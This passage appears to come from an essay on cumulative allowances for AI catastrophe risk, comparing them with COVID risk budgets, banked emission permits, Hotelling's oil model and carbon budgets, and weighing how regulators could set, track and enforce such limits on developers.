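An allowance that counts only the total risk judged from the outset has a loophole. Suppose a project has a 20 percent risk, which the allowance forbids. The government tosses a coin and runs the project if it lands heads. Judged before the toss, the risk is 10 percent, which the allowance permits. The government would therefore rank the coin toss above both running the project and not running it. Gul and Lantto show that, when preferences change smoothly with the probabilities, their weaker principle rules out ranking a mixture of two options above both. A strict limit is not smooth, so their theorem does not cover it directly, but the ranking is just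 as strange. If the coin lands heads, people face a 20 percent risk that their government promised not to impose. The regulator can close the loophole by recording each risk immediately before developers take it, when the result of the toss is known.

Someone who wants to restore the allowance might claim that survival changed the situation in a way the plan did not cover. Hill (2020), in *Dynamic consistency and ambiguity*, argues that a plan commits people only for the situations they envisaged. In Hill's example, an investor in a drug company compares two bets on how well a drug will work. Critics accuse her of inconsistency if her preference changes when the company reports that the result was not bad. They assume she expected a report stating only whether the result was bad. If she thought she might learn more, or nothing at all, her first choice was not a plan for that one report.

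A discovery nobody anticipated could excuse a government for changing its limit, but surviving the first period does not, because anyone who sets an allowance for two periods knows that they will need the second part only if the world survives the first.

### The uses of a budget that its critic concedes

*Mildly against COVID risk budgets* rejects budgets for someone who cannot infect others, then adds other people one at a time. In one example, the writer has a partner who enjoys calculation, and they agree that for every 300 microCOVIDs one of them accumulates in the days before a date, that person does half an hour of washing up for the other. Neither needs a limit, because the washing up already accounts for the harm.

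The housemate, by contrast, is sick of discussing COVID and does not want to report every outing. The two agree that the author can assume the housemate is always at 200 microCOVIDs, and that the housemate will speak up before exceeding that. The assumption is usually too high, so the author does about six extra minutes of washing up per date, but nobody has to ask about outings. The author, though happy to calculate, now has a limit too. Going above 200 would force the housemate into about two hours of unpleasant conversations with other contacts, while smaller risks would not.

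In a footnote, the author also concedes that people may not trust themselves to judge each case well, since they routinely exaggerate how much they will enjoy risky activities, and that a fixed limit at least bounds the damage. The author doubts that many people who keep budgets would give this reason. But a commenter who finds budgets useful says it is hard to weigh a party against an hour of life expectancy, and easier to weigh it against a trip to the grocery store that would use the same part of the budget.

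Both reasons support keeping the number fixed, but neither shows that it should cover a lifetime. COVID budgets reset every week. Someone who used 200 microCOVIDs a week would have about a 1 percent chance of infection in a year, and few people who kept such budgets seem to have worried about the total. People usually survived an infection, and the budget was a way to live with other people until conditions changed.

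### A regulator and several developers

The coordination argument applies more strongly to AI developers than to housemates. Suppose a regulator gives each of five companies a 2 percent share of a 10 percent allowance. Each company can plan its projects without knowing the others' plans, and the regulator knows that the total probability of catastrophe is at most 10 percent, even if the companies' risks are linked. If the companies could refill their shares each year for five years, they would together take 25 risks of 2 percent, for a total probability of about 40 percent if the risks are independent. Each company could still plan easily, but the companies and the public could no longer rely on the 10 percent limit.

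The risk contracts proposal gives a further reason why individual calculation is not enough. People might each think it reasonable to accept a one in 1,000 risk of destroying the world for a huge personal gain. If 1,000 people did so independently, the chance of destruction would be 63 percent. Each person's expected value can be positive because they count all of their own gain but only part of the loss. An expected-utility maximiser who has no use for a personal budget can therefore still want a budget for everybody.

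The essay suggests that housemates who like calculating should replace their shared budget with a *Pigouvian tax*, a charge equal to the harm that each person's risk imposes on the others. If a government valued avoiding catastrophe at $100 trillion, it would charge a company $1 trillion for a project with a 1 percent risk of causing one. The tax would not limit total risk, since companies that expected large enough profits would pay it and continue. It also has to be set correctly. The essay estimated that one sick person in a house of three would infect 0.6 housemates on average, but a commenter pointed out that the other two could also infect each other, which raises the figure to about 0.73. A charge based on the first estimate would be about a sixth too low.

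Another commenter on the essay remarks that a budget makes less sense among housemates who do whatever they want anyway. If a foreign developer outside the scheme ran a 5 percent risk, the companies inside it would have only 5.3 percent left under a 10 percent allowance for the whole world. If the outsider ran a 10 percent risk, the companies would have to stop, although stopping would not remove the outsider's risk. A government that cannot control foreign developers might reasonably set an allowance only for the risk its own companies add, as long as it does not present that figure as a limit on the total risk.

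The argument from biased judgment also carries over, because a developer about to release a profitable model has much stronger reasons than a partygoer to exaggerate the benefits. The essay favors correcting such a bias by looking back. After two weeks, someone who had risked 50 hours of life expectancy could ask whether the outings had been worth that much, and cut back if not. Developers can review benefits in this way, but they cannot learn from their records whether they were right about a small chance of extinction, because ten safe releases would look the same whether the true risk of each was 4 percent or 1 percent.

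An allowance gives less protection against underestimated risk, but it still limits how often assessors can make that mistake. Refilling it would let them repeat the mistake in every period.

A person who sets a budget to guard against their own bias can abandon it when tempted. Developers cannot refill an allowance that a regulator sets, but a safe first period gives them an argument for asking for more, and a government that wants the economic benefits may agree. It may have good reasons, such as unforeseen new benefits. The law could require the government to state the total risk from the original starting date whenever it raises the allowance. A government that restored the full 10 percent after the first period would then have to ask the public to accept a total of 13.6 percent.

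## Where the comparison with an oil reserve fails

A government can restore a risk allowance by passing a law, but it can't restore an oil reserve that way. Hotelling's model also assumes that the owner of an oil deposit can store the oil, has to pay to extract it, can stop extraction at will and knows how much has come out. A risk allowance differs from oil on each of these points, though some of the differences are smaller than they first appear.

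### Storage

Oil left underground this year is still there next year. A developer who cancels a training run with a 2 percent risk of catastrophe has no similar stock left over, because the danger never arises. At most, the developer keeps permission to take a 2 percent risk later, and only if the rule lets unused allowance carry over.

Power companies in the United States have held permissions of this kind. The Acid Rain Program, which limited sulphur dioxide emissions, issued permits every year and let companies save, or bank, the ones they did not need. *A Note on Market Power in an Emission Permits Market with Banking* (Liski and Montero, 2004) reports that companies used only 26.4 million of the 38.1 million permits for 1995 to 1999 and saved the other 30 percent for 2000 onward, when the limit became tighter.

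Saved permits behave much like oil, and their price rises at the rate of interest for as long as companies hold savings. Liski and Montero's formula for how long the savings last also works for risk, if a regulator issues permissions in units of cumulative hazard. Suppose the regulator issues 0.02 a year for five years and 0.005 a year after that. Developers would run 0.035 a year if they made no safety effort, the interest rate is 5 percent, and the cost of each further cut in hazard rises in proportion to the cuts already made. The number of years until the savings run out, T, satisfies

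(0.02 − 0.005) × 5 / (0.035 − 0.005) = T − (1 − e^(−0.05T)) / 0.05

The left side is the extra permission issued in the early years divided by the cut that developers must eventually make. It equals 2.5, so T is 10.9 years. Developers start at a hazard of about 0.018 a year, save their unused permission, and reduce the hazard smoothly to 0.005. If they could not save permission, they would keep the hazard at 0.02 a year for five years and then have to cut it by three quarters at once. The cumulative hazard over the 10.9 years is 0.13 in both cases, but the gradual path costs less.

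Liski and Montero also point out that the market for an oil deposit ends when the deposit is empty, whereas companies still receive and trade new permits every year after the saved ones are gone. An allowance with a fixed total has no yearly supply, so in this respect it resembles oil more than a permit system does. A regulator could add a small yearly supply to avoid an abrupt stop, but the total would then have no limit. At 0.005 a year, developers would use the equivalent of another 10 percent allowance every 21 years.

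A developer accumulates knowledge and computing power during a pause. In Gan's model, applying safety knowledge to one AI model leaves just as much for the next. Computing power quadruples in a year, so a company that starts a year late can follow its original development path with one eighth of its computers instead of half. These are good reasons to wait, whether or not the developer can carry unused risk forward.

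### The cost of using it

Oil stays in the ground unless someone pays to pump it, and an owner won't do that if pumping costs more than the oil sells for. Preserving a risk allowance, however, takes effort, because safety tests, security and slower releases are expensive. A developer who skips them pays nothing extra and uses up more of the allowance.

Pollution permits have the same reversed cost. Liski and Montero treat them as "extracted" at zero cost, with a price equal to the cost of cutting emissions by one more tonne. The price of a unit of risk would likewise be the cost of avoiding it. Suppose one company can cut its cumulative hazard by 0.01 for $2 billion and another would have to spend $5 billion for the same cut. If the regulator needs one such cut, the second company can pay the first to make it, which saves $3 billion and leaves the total hazard the same. This works only if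 the companies' risks are independent, because otherwise a cut in one company's hazard could change the total by a different amount.

Gan's scenario gives a rough idea of how much customers might lose from avoiding risk. Under the policy that spends the first year on safety research and lowers the risk to 8 percent, customers lose 13 percent of the value of five years of AI services, including everything they would have received in the first two years. If safety research is as productive as Gan's fitted value implies, a 7.5-month version of the policy is enough to stay within the ceiling and meet the deadline, and customers lose 4.1 percent.

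Another difference is that cheaper drilling tends to empty an oil field sooner, while cheaper safety measures make an allowance last longer. But developers may respond to better safety measures by making more releases. If new methods halve the hazard of each release and a company then makes three times as many, it uses the allowance one and a half times as fast.

### Stopping

An oil company can close a well and keep the remaining oil, but after a regulator stops AI development, the models already in use keep adding state hazard.

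If the models in use add 0.005 a month to the cumulative hazard, and safety research reduces that rate by Gan's fitted figure of 8.3 percent a month, the models will add another 0.058 after development stops. A 10 percent allowance permits a cumulative hazard of 0.105, so the regulator has to stop development with more than half of the allowance unused. If safety research achieved nothing, the same models would use the 0.058 in less than a year and then exceed the allowance.

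The reserve has to be much larger late in a fast takeoff. At full speed in Gan's scenario, state hazard reaches about 0.60 a month by the end, which would use up an untouched 10 percent allowance about five days after development stopped. Gan notes that a monthly ceiling has a similar problem, because if the state hazard alone is above the ceiling, the company cannot comply even by stopping development. Before any protection, the final model's state hazard is 57 times the scenario's ceiling. With every computer on safety research, the company would need at least 17.2 months to learn enough to reduce the hazard to the ceiling.

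The regulator could also order companies to withdraw their models, but customers would lose services they rely on, and nobody can recall a copy that other people have already downloaded. An allowance therefore needs a rule for models in use as well as for new ones. For example, developers could be required to show before each release that the regulator could still withdraw the model and that enough of the allowance would remain to cover its operation until it was withdrawn.

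### Measurement

An oil company meters every barrel it pumps but has to infer how many are left from test wells and surveys. With a risk allowance, the total is known exactly because somebody chose it, but the amount already used is uncertain. *CENTRY* therefore uses Bayesian estimates, which change as evidence arrives, so the remaining balance can change even if nobody has taken any further risk.

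Years without a catastrophe do little to check the estimates when the possible risks are all small. Suppose assessors think it equally likely that development carries a risk of 1 percent a year or 2 percent a year. After five safe years, they should think the lower figure 51.3 percent likely. They still don't know whether developers have used 0.05 or 0.10 of a 0.105 allowance, so about half of it may be left, or almost none. Only a catastrophe would be strong evidence, and it would come too late to correct the account.

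An owner who overestimates an oil deposit will find out when the oil runs out, but a regulator who underestimates the risk of catastrophe gets no such signal. Developers can far exceed the allowance while the regulator's records still show plenty of it left.

### Carbon budgets

Developers can physically continue after the total risk reaches 10 percent, just as countries can keep emitting after they use up a *carbon budget*. A carbon budget is the amount of carbon dioxide that humanity can emit while limiting global warming to a chosen temperature with a chosen probability. The comparison is useful because a carbon budget has a physical basis that a risk allowance lacks, yet people still had to choose its size.

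The physical basis for a carbon budget is that warming is nearly proportional to the total carbon dioxide ever emitted. Lahn (2020), in *Changing climate change*, a history of the concept, explains that this is because two effects roughly cancel out. Each extra tonne in the atmosphere traps less heat than the one before, but the oceans also absorb a smaller share of it, so more stays in the air. A tonne therefore adds about the same warming whenever it is emitted. Matthews, Tokarska and colleagues (2020), in *Opportunities and challenges in using remaining carbon budgets to guide climate policy*, give a central estimate of 0.45°C for every 1,000 billion tonnes. At the 2026 rate of 43.3 billion tonnes a year, that is about 0.02°C a year.

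Log-survival losses, like the warming from carbon emissions, add up to the same total in any order. For risk this can be proved mathematically, while for carbon it is a regularity in climate models that could weaken, for instance if thawing permafrost released much more carbon than modelled. But climate scientists can estimate the warming per tonne and check it against measured temperatures, and no one has an equivalent figure for AI. Governments could count chips or computing power, but if the hazard rises as steeply with capability as Gan assumes, an hour of computing late in the takeoff is far more dangerous than an hour at the start.

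Lahn's history shows how a policy tool came to look like a fact of nature. Some researchers and governments had used emission budgets for planning since the 1980s. Around 2009, several teams published calculations based on the near-proportional link. The IPCC, the UN's climate science panel, had not used the carbon budget in its 2007 report, but these calculations gave the concept a central place in its 2013–14 report. One scientist told Lahn with enthusiasm that the new version needed "no economics, no optimization, nothing". Lahn points out that this is ironic, because the idea of a budget came from economics.

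The temperature limit was still a political choice. Scientists mostly worked with 2°C because the European Union had proposed it. Some developing countries wanted a stricter limit and asked the IPCC to add budgets for 1.5°C. Few published studies had calculated these budgets, so scientists produced them for the report using models designed for higher temperatures.

The size of the budget depends heavily on these choices. The table compares the latest carbon figures with risk allowances of three sizes. The carbon figures come from the Global Carbon Project, a research group, as cited in Portfolio's *Megtorpanó kibocsátás, gyorsuló melegedés* (2026), a Hungarian news article.

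| Chosen limit | What remains | How long it lasts at a constant rate |
|---|---|---|
| Warming of 1.5°C | 150 billion tonnes | Under 4 years |
| Warming of 1.7°C | 510 billion tonnes | About 12 years |
| Warming of 2°C | 1,035 billion tonnes | About 24 years |
| Catastrophe risk of 5% | 0.051 | 2.6 years |
| Catastrophe risk of 10% | 0.105 | 5.3 years |
| Catastrophe risk of 50% | 0.693 | 34.7 years |

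The carbon rows assume emissions at the current rate, and the risk rows assume a hazard rate of 0.02 a year. Raising the temperature limit by half a degree makes the remaining budget seven times as large. The budget also depends on the chosen probability of staying below the limit. In the IPCC estimates that Matthews and colleagues cite, the world could emit 420 billion tonnes from 2018 onward and have a two-in-three chance of staying below 1.5°C, or 840 billion tonnes and have a one-in-three chance.

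The size of a small budget also depends heavily on details that few voters would notice. According to a Scientific American article, climate scientist Zeke Hausfather told reporters that minor differences in method can have a relatively large effect on the result when the limit is as strict as 1.5°C. The article adds that the result differs greatly depending on whether the budget is the amount that would take the world across the limit or the amount that would keep it below.

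Estimates of the remaining carbon budget also change from year to year. In November 2025, the Global Carbon Project's figure for 1.5°C was 170 billion tonnes, according to SITA's Slovak news report *Planéta sa dusí! Emisie fosílnych palív v roku 2025 prekonajú všetky rekordy* (2025). A year later it was 150 billion, although the world had emitted about 43 billion tonnes in between. If both figures count from the start of the following year, researchers had revised the remaining budget upward by about 23 billion tonnes, or more than half a year of emissions. A risk account would need revising too, but there would be no equivalent of the century and a half of temperature records that helps researchers revise the carbon budget.

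### Which harms count

Carbon budgets leave out methane and other gases, so scientists must first subtract an estimate of the warming those gases cause. A risk allowance would likewise depend on which risks it counts. Suppose the world faces a 3 percent risk of an extinction-level pandemic over the next ten years. An AI project would add a 1 percent extinction risk from AI but cut the pandemic risk to 1 percent, so the total risk would fall from 3 percent to 1.99 percent. The project would use up one percentage point of an allowance for AI risk alone, but free about one point of an allowance for all causes.

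An all-causes allowance seems better for deciding on this project, since people who want to avoid extinction should not care what causes it. But it would let AI companies take credit for benefits that are easy to claim and hard to check. A government might reasonably count only the AI risk against the allowance and weigh the pandemic benefit separately when deciding whether the project is worth the risk.

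Anyone setting the allowance also has to decide whose conduct counts. Matthews and colleagues list allocation among the main choices behind a carbon budget, because each country's share of the same total depends on the principle of fairness used. Allocation is harder for AI risk. A tonne of carbon dioxide causes the same warming wherever someone emits it, and inspectors can usually trace it to its source. But if one company copies another's dangerous method and causes a catastrophe, there is no obvious way to split the risk between them.

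### Going over the limit

The world is about to exceed the carbon budget for 1.5°C. According to Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026), the UN's latest report on the subject concludes that a significant overshoot is now unavoidable. The aim is now to limit the overshoot and return to 1.5°C by 2100, which would require removing about 320 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air. The budget did not stop anyone from emitting, and governments could use its size only to measure how far they would exceed their own limit.

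Some scientists worried about this in 2009, when the concept was new. Ken Caldeira, who had helped establish the link between total emissions and warming, objected to calling any amount of emissions "allowable" because he thought it would encourage politicians to "let the guys down the road deal with it". A government that announces a 10 percent risk allowance might have the same problem. Using the first few percent would seem harmless, and the difficult decision would fall to whoever was in office when the allowance ran out.

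People can make up for exceeding a carbon budget by removing carbon dioxide from the air, if removal works at that scale, but they can't make up for exceeding a risk allowance, because later precautions can reduce only the risks still ahead.

Carbon also has a partial equivalent of state risk. Matthews and colleagues note that past emissions may cause some further warming or cooling after emissions stop. This leaves scientists unsure how much of the budget is already committed. A regulator would be similarly unsure how much of an AI allowance is committed by models that companies have released but whose capabilities are not yet known.

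### A promise or a stock

This gives some support to the view that an allowance is a promise about conduct rather than a stock. A driver who keeps to 50 miles an hour where the limit is 70 does not earn the right to drive at 90 later. Similarly, a government that promises to keep the risk of catastrophe below 10 percent has not given anyone a right to impose 10 percent, and if the risk ends up at 2 percent, nothing has been wasted.

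Gan also describes ceilings and deadlines as promises, and the term fits because, unlike stocks, they may be impossible to keep. In Gan's scenario, no rule can guarantee both the monthly ceiling and the deadline if safety research might be less than 57 percent as productive as assumed, but the regulator could still announce both. An oil deposit cannot fail in this way because its size doesn't depend on what anyone announces, whereas an announced allowance of 10 percent may be smaller than the risk that existing models already carry.

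One reply is that economists also treat purely legal limits as exhaustible. Companies save sulphur permits, sell them and run out of them. Liski and Montero require the total number of permits issued up to the end of the banking period to equal total emissions in that time, and they call this equivalent to the condition that an oil deposit is eventually empty. Kalkuhl and Edenhofer apply the same kind of analysis to a carbon budget in *Managing the climate rent*. A legal limit can also matter more than a physical one. According to the IPCC's 2014 report, the world's fossil fuels contained many times more carbon than the budgets for 1.5 and 2°C allowed. If governments enforced those budgets, most of the fuel would stay in the ground, and the scarce resource would be permission to burn it.

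The reply is right about how companies would behave. If a regulator enforces a fixed total and lets unused permission carry over, a developer who uses some now has less for later and will plan accordingly, even though the limit is a legal fiction.

But the reply does not settle what the people at risk have agreed to. Oil left in the ground forever brings its owner nothing, whereas unused risk benefits everyone who would have died in the catastrophe, so a government has no reason to want the whole allowance used. It could issue companies tradeable permits to draw on the allowance, cancel those that nobody needs, and promise the public that 10 percent is the most risk it will allow, not the amount it expects.

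### What resource economics still shows

As in Hotelling's model, using some of a catastrophe allowance early leaves less for later. The planner can also compare the benefit of the last bit of risk taken in each period, as in that model, after correcting for the chance that a catastrophe destroys later benefits. Both points require only a fixed total and a rule that lets people choose when to use it.

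The prediction that the price rises at the rate of interest needs stronger assumptions, including that developers trust the government not to cancel unused permissions. Suppose the interest rate is 5 percent and developers think there is a 10 percent chance each year that the government will cancel theirs. They will save their permissions only if they expect the price to rise by about 17 percent a year. Otherwise they will use them now, and the danger will come earlier. The risk of extinction doesn't affect the prediction in this way, because a catastrophe would destroy money in the bank as well as permissions, so it gives developers no reason to prefer one over the other.

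Kalkuhl and Edenhofer study this problem for carbon, where imperfect commitment or insecure property rights can make resource owners discount the future more heavily. They find that an emissions trading scheme is robust to this heavier discounting if permits can't be saved or borrowed, while a tax on the resource would have to be adjusted. For AI, this is an argument for a yearly or monthly ceiling with no carry-over, because developers who fear cancellation can't rush to use next year's permission before they have it. A government that wants the flexibility of a cumulative allowance has to be credible enough that companies will wait.

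When one large company holds all the saved permits in Liski and Montero's model, it sells them more slowly than a competitive market would. The price starts higher and rises more slowly than the rate of interest, and the permits last longer. A dominant AI company that owned most of a tradeable allowance might also hold on to it. This would delay some of the risk, which the public might welcome, but it would also keep rivals out of the market, and the company could still use its whole allowance later.

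If a total is finite and has no end date, the rate of use must also fall to almost zero. This applies to risk as well as carbon. Matthews and colleagues conclude that carbon emissions must reach net zero for the temperature to stop rising.

A total does not determine the path, though. *Beyond carbon budgets*, an article on the Norwegian site Energi og Klima, argues that a carbon budget is too aggregated to guide policy and that governments need the full pathway of emissions. The objection is stronger for AI. Developers could use a stock of 0.105 in a single month, or at 0.02 a year for about five years. The total risk would be 10 percent in both cases, but the second path would give them about five years to learn, correct bad estimates and decide that the remaining risk was not worth taking.
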